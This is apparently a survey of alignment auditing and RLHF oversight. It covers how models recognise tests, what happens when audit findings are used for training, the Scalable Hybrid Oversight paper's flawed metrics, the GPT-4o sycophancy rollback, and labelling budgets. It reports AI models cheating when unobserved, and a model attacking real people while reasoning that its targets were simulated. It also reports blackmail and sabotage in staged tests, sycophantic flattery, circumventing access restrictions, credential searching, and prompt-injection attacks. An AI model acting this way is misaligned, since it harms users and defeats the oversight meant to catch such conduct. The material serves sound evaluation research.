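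Petri scored low because its default seeds mostly stage high-stakes chances for sabotage, where few of the 14 behaviours show up. Its transcripts did help with deferring to users, a behaviour that emerges over several turns. The investigator identified it in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. The investigator identified an unusual concern for animal welfare less often with the transcripts (37 runs) than without them (60). A developer who relies on the default seeds will find the faults their writers had in mind, so each new product or training method needs its own seeds.

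### Models that recognise a test

Auditors want to know how a model behaves in use, but they observe it in tests, which current models often recognise. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

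A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's attempt to measure how often the suspicion affects behaviour. An AI investigator read the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

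A model is likely to behave better when it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

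*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks at OpenAI, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations during real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and a wrong description lowered it. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that meets a locked file might treat it as a test of persistence and break the lock, when the auditors wanted to see whether it would stop and ask.

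The two findings can be reconciled. The line that peralice added told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured, and in a setting built around an obvious shortcut, the model could easily infer which behaviour would count as good. Auditors therefore cannot use a fixed correction to estimate behaviour in use from a test result. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly by comparing test results with records of real use, but this is possible only for situations that have already come up.

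Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether models sabotage safety research and how well they can tell evaluation from deployment. Following this group's work, Petri's developers separate two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the situation itself, such as unusual authority that the model could abuse, and removing them would spoil the test. Others come from poor staging, such as a user who acts implausibly or tools that return contradictory results.

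Petri 2.0 tries to make audits more realistic in two ways. A second model checks each of the auditor's moves and asks for a rewrite if it looks unrealistic, and people added concrete names, places and background to the seeds. Together, the changes reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the checking model alone and 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone. These figures count only cases where the model said that it was in a test, and Anthropic has no firm evidence yet on unspoken awareness. The added realism also made some target models look better behaved, because the chances to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material, and those models overlooked them.

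Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

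### When audit results become a training target

When an audit finds a fault, developers will want to train it away, and the audit itself is the quickest source of training data. If they use it, the audit's score becomes another proxy that can be over-optimised, like a reward model's score.

Kutasov and colleagues tried this with the faults that had appeared in Claude 4. Their tests were three staged temptations, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation:

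| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that resist the temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

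(A token is a word or word fragment.) The last two rows are equally good on these tests. But on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, training on similar scenarios brought no improvement, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model has no tools and nothing to gain, so the drop to 1% could not have come from memorising the test's format.

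The released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

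When the researchers used Anthropic's existing reward model to choose which responses to train on, the result was even worse than the 15% from filtering with a prompted AI judge. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios, a gap in training that an audit had exposed.

Training directly on an audit's findings is reasonable when the test covers the whole fault. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a particular jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Once the model resists that trick, the problem is solved. They considered blackmail in a staged scenario a symptom of a wider problem, and training the blackmail away removed their best sign of that problem.

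### Keeping some audits out of training

The remedy is to reserve some audits for measurement only. These have to differ in kind from the audits used in training, with other temptations, other tools and a different way of generating the scenarios. The separate audit in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments revealed the problem because it differed in this way. A random split of the scenarios is not enough. If a developer generates 1,000 blackmail scenarios, trains on 900 and tests on the rest, the model will probably pass for the same reason that Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests.

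Reserved audits also lose their value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that each fail 5% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 reserved scenarios. There is a 53% chance that at least one version will fail no more than once. If the developer chose that version and reported its result, a model that fails 5% of the time would appear to fail at most 1% of the time, even though no version trained on the scenarios. The developer needs a set of unused scenarios to measure the chosen version.

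Kutasov and colleagues also run some of this risk. They form a hypothesis about the cause of a fault, test it, and then try fixes until one works well on a reserved audit. Choosing among a few fixes fits the model to the audit far less than training on thousands of its scenarios would, but after enough attempts the audit result will be too optimistic. They guard against this partly by also tracking broader audits.

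Publishing an audit can also make it less useful for testing later models. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their pre-training data. It may be in the data of later models. Petri's seeds are public, which lets other laboratories check and extend them, but they may also end up in future training data. Developers who rely on public seeds therefore need private ones as well, and people have to keep writing new seeds.

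Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the reserved audits, which tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing. Kutasov and colleagues say that this result covers only their current tests and does not guarantee how the model will behave in other situations. They also say that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out a situation in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action.

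## Running human feedback, reward model and audits as one system

When an audit reveals a fault, somebody has to turn the finding into new labels or a different reward, or decide not to release the model. In *Scalable Human Oversight for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Ayankoya, Kuyoro and colleagues at Babcock University in Nigeria propose Scalable Hybrid Oversight (SHO), a system that connects these steps.

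### The Scalable Hybrid Oversight loop

SHO runs as a cycle:

1. People judge outputs only where the model seems uncertain or the subject is risky, such as medicine or law. They rate whole conversations instead of single replies.
2. A reward model learns from these judgements and from cheaper signals, such as whether a reply agrees with a knowledge base or makes the user rephrase the question.
3. The policy trains against the reward model.
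4. Auditors try to provoke failures with adversarial prompts, repeat standard tests and look for unusual patterns in the model's internal representations of its responses.
5. Five metrics score the audited responses. Low-scoring responses go back to people, and their corrections become training data for the reward model.

One of the paper's test questions is why vaccines are linked to autism. The model trained with standard RLHF answered that there was no scientific evidence of a link but that the matter was debated. In SHO, an audit should flag this as a factual error and send it to a person, who would prefer a reply that plainly rejects the link. The reward model would learn from that comparison, and the next audit would check whether the policy still describes the link as debated. If the reward model had favoured the hedged answer, more training without this correction would have reinforced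 it.

Ayankoya and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter policy in three ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, standard RLHF and SHO. The SHO reward model was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters. They trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, statements checked against sources such as Wikipedia, and examples from ETHICS, a set of moral dilemmas, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that can lead models to write abuse. RoBERTa-large normally accepts at most 512 tokens at once, too few for many of the long conversations that SHO is meant to judge.

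The audit used 1,200 adversarial prompts from experts, paraphrasing scripts and a language model. Some contained false premises or insults, while others led the audited model towards a harmful conclusion over several turns.

### Reported gains over RLHF

The main measure is the intent fidelity score, a weighted average of the five metrics:

score = w₁·SC + w₂·VAS + w₃·BCI + w₄·SRR + w₅·CR

The weights w₁ to w₅ add up to one. The table explains the abbreviations:

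| Metric | What it measures | RLHF | SHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic concordance (SC) | Similarity to a reference answer | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Value alignment score (VAS) | Share of outputs that classifiers accept as ethical | 77.4 | 85.8 |
| Behavioural consistency index (BCI) | Share of prompts on which rewording does not change the model's behaviour | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| Safe response rate (SRR) | Share of outputs that are not unsafe, biased or toxic | 92.1 | 96.5 |
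| Correction responsiveness (CR) | How often the model corrects itself after a user objects | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| Intent fidelity score | Weighted average | 82.6 | 89.3 |

Ayankoya and colleagues adjusted the weights for different tasks and did not publish them. Equal weights would give 77.4 for RLHF and 85.3 for SHO. SHO leads on all five metrics, so any fixed set of weights would put it first.

SHO also failed on fewer adversarial prompts, a reported total of 24.6% compared with 45.9% for RLHF. On prompts unlike those used in training, its performance dropped by 5.8 points and RLHF's by 12.1. In a separate comparison on HH-RLHF, SHO scored 88.9 and Constitutional AI 84.7.

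Ayankoya and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Intent fidelity score | Adversarial failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full SHO | 89.3 | 24.6% |
| SHO without audits | 83.1 | 37.2% |
| SHO without the reward model | 81.5 | 36.1% |
| SHO without active human feedback | 80.9 | 35.9% |
| Standard RLHF | 82.6 | 45.9% |

On the composite score, two of the reduced versions did worse than RLHF, and SHO without audits beat RLHF by only half a point. The parts may work well only in combination. The reduced versions may also have been badly set up, which can't be ruled out because the paper does not explain what replaced each missing part. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so a poor substitute for the reward model would make the original look more valuable than it was.

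### Problems with the measurements

SHO is meant to reduce human labour, but the paper's evidence that it does so is unusable. The paper defines oversight efficiency as the human feedback required for each percentage point of improvement, so a lower figure should be better, yet it presents SHO's 1.78 as an improvement on RLHF's 0.64. By that definition, SHO needed 2.8 times as much feedback per point. If the figures are really improvement per unit of feedback, SHO needed 64% less. The paper gives no count of human labels for any method, so readers cannot tell which interpretation is right.

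The results tables contain other errors. The table that breaks down the composite score prints the efficiency figures in the composite column, so SHO appears to score 1.78. Another table covers only unfamiliar prompts from HH-RLHF and ETHICS, yet all four of its figures for full SHO are identical to the overall results. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly since SHO reportedly does worse on unfamiliar prompts.

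A more basic problem is that HH-RLHF, ETHICS and RealToxicityPrompts were used for both training and testing. The classifiers behind the value alignment score were also trained on ETHICS and RealToxicityPrompts, so they may share the reward model's mistakes. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is not in the reward model's listed training data, but the paper lists it among the tests that auditors run repeatedly during training. Failures on the adversarial prompts were also fed back into the training loop, and the paper does not mention holding out a separate set for the final measurement.

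The composite score also helped produce the model it was later used to evaluate. Ayankoya and colleagues used it on validation data to decide when to stop training the reward model. They do not say whether the reward model in the RLHF comparison had the same advantage.

The total for adversarial failures is also doubtful, because it is the sum of four categories: 6.8% factual errors, 5.4% ethical violations, 3.5% toxic or unsafe outputs and 8.9% inconsistencies. This sum is correct only if no response failed in more than one way, but a reply that accepts a harmful false premise could be both a factual error and an ethical violation. Even with complete overlap, the total would be at least 8.9%. Elsewhere the paper reports that SHO passed 94.2% of adversarial test cases, which implies that only 5.8% failed. Overlap can't explain this difference, although the two results might come from different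 prompts or definitions of failure.

Assuming that the categories add up to the total also gives an implausible result in the tests with parts removed. For those versions, the paper lists three categories and a total, so subtraction gives the rate of toxic outputs. That rate is 3.5% for full SHO and zero without audits, which would mean that removing the audits eliminated toxic outputs even though the safe response rate fell from 96.5% to 92.8%.

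In every category, the failure rate was 42% to 56% lower than with RLHF, regardless of how the categories overlap. But shared training and test data could explain some of the difference.

### What the design adds

SHO uses audit failures as a source of labelling tasks, which is useful because active querying can miss responses that the reward model confidently overrates. An audit doesn't rely on the reward model's score, so it may catch these responses, provided that its graders don't share the model's blind spots.

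A fair test would train three policies with the same number of new human labels, perhaps 5,000 each. People would label random outputs for the first policy, uncertain outputs for the second and audit failures for the third. Others who had not seen any of the training prompts would then write new adversarial prompts to test all three. This would show whether labelling audit failures is a better use of people's time than labelling random or uncertain outputs, which the SHO experiments cannot show.

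SHO can also continue auditing after release. Auditing every response raised the average response time from 243 milliseconds with RLHF to 298, while periodic audits raised it to only 262. However, an audit is of little use if nobody acts on its results or if it does not test for the fault that matters, and both problems occurred at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The ChatGPT update withdrawn for sycophancy

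On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

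For example, suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.64. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Each reward's scores are the same in both cases, so testing each reward separately would not reveal the problem.

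ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so user ratings were not scarce. But a thumbs-up mostly records how a reply seemed at the time. Somebody who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may rate the reply highly and regret it months later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have made the reward model better at predicting users' immediate reactions, not whether replies helped them in the long run.

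The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured user approval, much as the new reward did |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

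The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings should do well on these whether or not its answers have improved, so the trial provides less independent confirmation than it appeared to.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related behaviour, but had not made this work part of its release process. It could have run a simple audit by asking the model to assess the same plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the answers.

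OpenAI's measurements of the update were favourable but its testers had doubts, and the company released it. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the fault clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or flaws in personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. Neither account gives the reward signals' old or new weights, so outsiders cannot check how much the training changed.

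The episode also shows a gap in SHO, which sends failures back to people but has no rule for cases where those people disagree with the metrics. In this case, the judgement of a few experts who had spent time with the model was a better guide than a much larger number of quick ratings.

### Tracing a fault back to its reward

An audit can sometimes identify the reward that caused a fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd verbal habit that spread through several models. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later analysis found that 66.7% of mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

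OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Although this reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, the habit spread, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions. Reusing the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning could reinforce the habit.

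OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words from its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to suppress the habit in Codex with an instruction. The goblin metaphors were harmless, but a more serious fault could spread in the same way, and developers may correct the reward too late for the next model. Collecting more human labels first could also have wasted effort, because annotators might have marked thousands of goblin metaphors as bad while the Nerdy reward continued to encourage them.

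### Audit findings in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a laboratory's report on a model's training and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that people still contribute at several points. Crowdworkers choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures. The card's description of their work includes no numbers. Anthropic also reviews training data, collects reports from pilot users and runs an automated behavioural audit.

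Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase. After developers correct a fault, auditors also need to check for the opposite fault.

Developers sometimes release a model without first retraining it to fix problems found in testing. When tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found problems, including some with child safety, Anthropic dealt with most of them by changing the instructions in its chat app and left the training fix to future models. This is quick, but customers who use the models through other software may not get the same instructions.

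OpenAI changed its training after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved while attempting very difficult hacking exercises. It trained their successor, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and respect safety restrictions. It then tested Astra by planting an easier but forbidden target outside the assigned exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

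OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but had not trained it on planted targets built for this test. The result is therefore some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. In another test, which OpenAI built after training ended, Astra encountered warnings and access restrictions while working. It tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

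UK AISI tested Astra on a different version of the problem, using simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ. Even so, UK AISI's exercises revealed a fault that never appeared in OpenAI's planted-target test.

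The same card shows what can happen when one kind of automated attacker supplies both training and test data. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to generate prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. On internal tests with GPT-Red, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would fall from 44% to 3%. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company, the estimated chance fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests use different attacks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but some of the internal improvement may be specific to GPT-Red.

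OpenAI also uses its own records to audit models. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff and had Astra and Sol redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which gives developers a specific behaviour to correct.

Such audits depend on finding the relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for incidents in which Claude reached real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts. It discovered the omission, and the fourth incident, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including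 some from reinforcement learning.

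## Cost and reliability compared with standard RLHF

Research on label-efficient training usually reports how many training labels a method saves. A developer also pays for the judgements used to decide when to stop training, for people to review audits, and for computing.

### What belongs in the budget

A simple account of the cost is:

total = p · (initial labels + update labels + validation labels) + w · audit hours + computing

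Here p is the price of a label and w is the hourly pay of the people who review audits. For expert labels, p is the expert's hourly rate multiplied by the time each judgement takes. A method that needs a tenth of the initial and update labels may leave the other terms unchanged or increase them.

The price of a label varies about a thousandfold. Workers on the recruitment site Prolific labelled TikTok comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) at $0.083 each. Liu and colleagues reported $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). Zhu and Kang assume about $100 per expert data point in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

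Each remaining label may also cost more. Active querying sends people the comparisons the reward model is least certain about. If these take five times as long to judge as random pairs, a tenfold reduction in labels only halves the labelling cost. Careful labelling also takes longer, and Liu and colleagues' annotators improved the reward model far more when they had guidelines and fact-checking tools.

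In RLTHF, which sends doubtful AI labels to people, collecting human labels in several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. However, Xu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from very small batches. They recommend about two rounds, because each one takes more computing and another wait for people's answers.

The human labour that validation would require is easy to overlook when a simulator supplies the judgements. For their offline RLHF baseline, Asghari and colleagues chose the saved version of the policy with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. A run of 200,000 labels saves about 20 versions, so people would have to make 20,000 comparisons to choose one, as many as the efficient algorithm needed for its entire training. With one human vote per comparison, each win rate would still have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

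How much the cost of computing matters depends on the project. Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train leading models. The estimate is probably too high, because it compares labelling companies' revenue from all customers with the cost of the final training runs of six models. In their clearest example, training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which they value at $60,000.

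Computing can also cost more than human labels. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The reinforcement learning phase of one 2026 model, Beam, took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or about $28 million at an assumed $4 per hour. Buying 200,000 crowd labels at $1.30 each would add less than 1% to that.

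Some methods need fewer human labels but more computation. Ye and Benton had the proxy grade each story six times when it worked from a rubric, so a 350-step round with 64 stories per step took about 134,000 gradings. Auditing can also add computation that grows with use. In experiments by Ayankoya and colleagues, checking every response raised the computation per response by 19% compared with standard RLHF.

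### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, compared human and synthetic data at the same budgets. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpful conversation and on summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO.

The human pairs came from existing datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations or posts from the viewpoint of randomly chosen personas, along with two responses to each. Qwen3-32B then compared the two responses 32 times, in random order, and its majority verdict became the label.

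The price of $1.30 comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses from a model. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, and judging accounted for more than 98% of the cost. A single vote agreed with the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness, so a developer willing to accept noisier labels could use one vote per pair and cut the price to about $0.0005.

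For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested both at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response on 2,048 test prompts.

Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summaries. After that, more data helped little or made them worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the extra pairs contained little new information because they all came from one small generator and one judge. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in reward models, where adding 12 million uncurated public pairs did not improve on the starting model.

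As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A developer can track this share at almost no cost and run a full evaluation when it jumps. It is only a warning sign, since a model can get worse without the share rising.

Human data improved the models much more slowly. On helpfulness, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the three human datasets, stayed close to the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data remained behind synthetic data for all three models even at $13,000. Qwen's summary win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human pairs, recovered at about 6,000 and reached 53% at 12,000, which would cost $15,600.

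The human datasets also differed greatly in quality. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, were worse than the untrained models. Restricting the topics and removing pairs with similar scores did not fix this. Reddit users vote without being asked to judge helpfulness, so a joke can outscore a useful answer.

The dollar comparison depends heavily on the assumed price per human pair. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. But at Liu and colleagues' lowest price of $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. On helpfulness, human data would still cost more than synthetic data, but a few times as much instead of about a hundred times as much.

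On summaries, about 5,000 synthetic pairs brought most of the improvement, and 10,000 human pairs were not enough to match it, so price does not explain the result. Some of the advantage may come from better example responses, because the models imitated the preferred responses before they trained on the comparisons. Much of the human summary data contains responses from models built in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of better examples from that of the labels.

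### The objection to the AI judge

One AI judge labelled the synthetic pairs, and another, gpt-oss-20b, scored the finished models. If the two share preferences that people do not, the scores will favour synthetic data. AI judges from different companies share many of their confident errors, so scoring with a different model offers limited protection.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the scoring judge against human labels. Two of the researchers each judged 50 random comparisons per task:

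| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and AI judge | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. The check also measures only average agreement, so a judge could agree with people 75% of the time and still make most of its errors in favour of models trained on synthetic data.

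Length is one possible source of such a bias. Models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter responses on average, which Banerjee and colleagues consider evidence against the usual explanation that AI judges favour long answers. For summaries, however, they told the judge to require conciseness before considering coverage and accuracy. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data, so these instructions may have favoured the models trained on synthetic data.

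A direct test would have people compare responses from a model trained on human data with responses from one trained on synthetic data, without knowing which is which. About 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. At $1.30 each, they would cost $260.

### Random mixing and targeted correction

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. The helpfulness data still contained 1.3 to 6.7 synthetic pairs for every human pair. On average, the mixture did not beat the better of the two pure sources, and it was sometimes worse than both. On summaries, Llama's win rate was 52% to 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for the best synthetic result.

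This seems to contradict RLTHF, where adding human labels for 6 or 7% of pairs did better than labelling every pair by hand. But the mixed runs combined unrelated human and synthetic pairs in one training set. No one corrected the synthetic labels, and nothing directed human effort towards the judge's likely mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also found that randomly chosen human labels helped little. On HH-RLHF, each human label raised the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much when the algorithm chose the pair as when the pair was chosen at random. On summaries, the ratio was 5.3. Targeted labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by about 15 points, so the same number of random labels must have raised it by only about one point.

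In both studies, therefore, adding human labels at random to a large set of AI labels is a poor use of money. Xu and colleagues' evidence for targeting human labels is weakened by their use of a reward model to determine which labels were correct. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the limit they found for synthetic data.

### Two worked budgets

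The first example compares 200,000 crowd labels with 20,000 well-chosen ones, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, with each label costing $1.30. The second compares 100,000 expert gradings, roughly the number used in Ye and Benton's direct training, with 10,000. Each grading takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so it costs $50.

Both examples include the same audit, in which reviewers paid $100 an hour check 3,000 random outputs and spend 60 hours reading transcripts from an automated audit. If they find no failures in the 3,000 outputs, they can rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,000. Checking an output takes ten minutes in the first example and half an hour in the second. The crowd budgets also include 20,000 comparisons for choosing between saved versions. The smaller expert budget includes ten checks for over-optimisation, each covering 100 outputs. Direct training does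 not need these checks because the expert already scores every training output.

| | Crowd, 200,000 labels | Crowd, 20,000 labels | Experts, 100,000 gradings | Experts, 10,000 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | $260,000 | $26,000 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Validation and stopping | $26,000 | $26,000 | – | $50,000 |
| Audit review | $56,000 | $56,000 | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| Total before computing | $342,000 | $108,000 | $5,156,000 | $706,000 |

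Using a tenth as many labels cuts costs by a factor of 3.2 with crowd labels and 7.3 with expert labels. If the developer audits three versions of the model instead of one, the factor for crowd labels drops to about two.

Once the other costs are included, the exact number of labels saved matters less. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or exceeded the results of ordinary data collection with as little as a sixth of the annotations. With a sixfold saving, the smaller crowd budget would be $125,000 instead of $108,000.

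Developing the method also costs money. If an engineer who costs $300,000 a year spends nine months building and tuning the active querying system, that work costs $225,000, nearly all of the $234,000 saved on crowd labels in the first run. Net savings would be larger in later runs because the developer could reuse the system. With experts, the $4.5 million saved on gradings would be 20 times the development cost.

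The expert example assumes that every grading takes equally long, which may overstate the proxy's saving. Direct training needs only a score, while the best proxies learned from written critiques. If an expert can score a plan in ten minutes but needs half an hour to write a critique, the full set of scores costs $1.7 million, and the proxy cuts grading costs by a factor of 3.3 instead of ten.

### Evidence from live human labellers

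Most of these experiments used models or stored labels instead of the people whose work the method was meant to reduce. Standard RLHF has much stronger evidence from live labellers. Christiano, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all collected labels from people, and Stiennon's and Ouyang's groups also had people evaluate the finished models. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers to test whether fresh labels helped during training.

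Liu and colleagues' curation project is the largest test with live annotators of a method that combines human and AI labels. It shows that human checking is valuable, but it doesn't measure how many labels the pipeline saved, because labelling all 26 million pairs by hand for comparison would have been too expensive.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used active learning with paid workers, though to train a hate speech classifier instead of a language model. Its costs show when choosing labels carefully is worth the effort:

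| Labels | Workers on Prolific | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 530, chosen by active learning | $44 | $0.57 |
| 3,800 | $316 | $4.10 |

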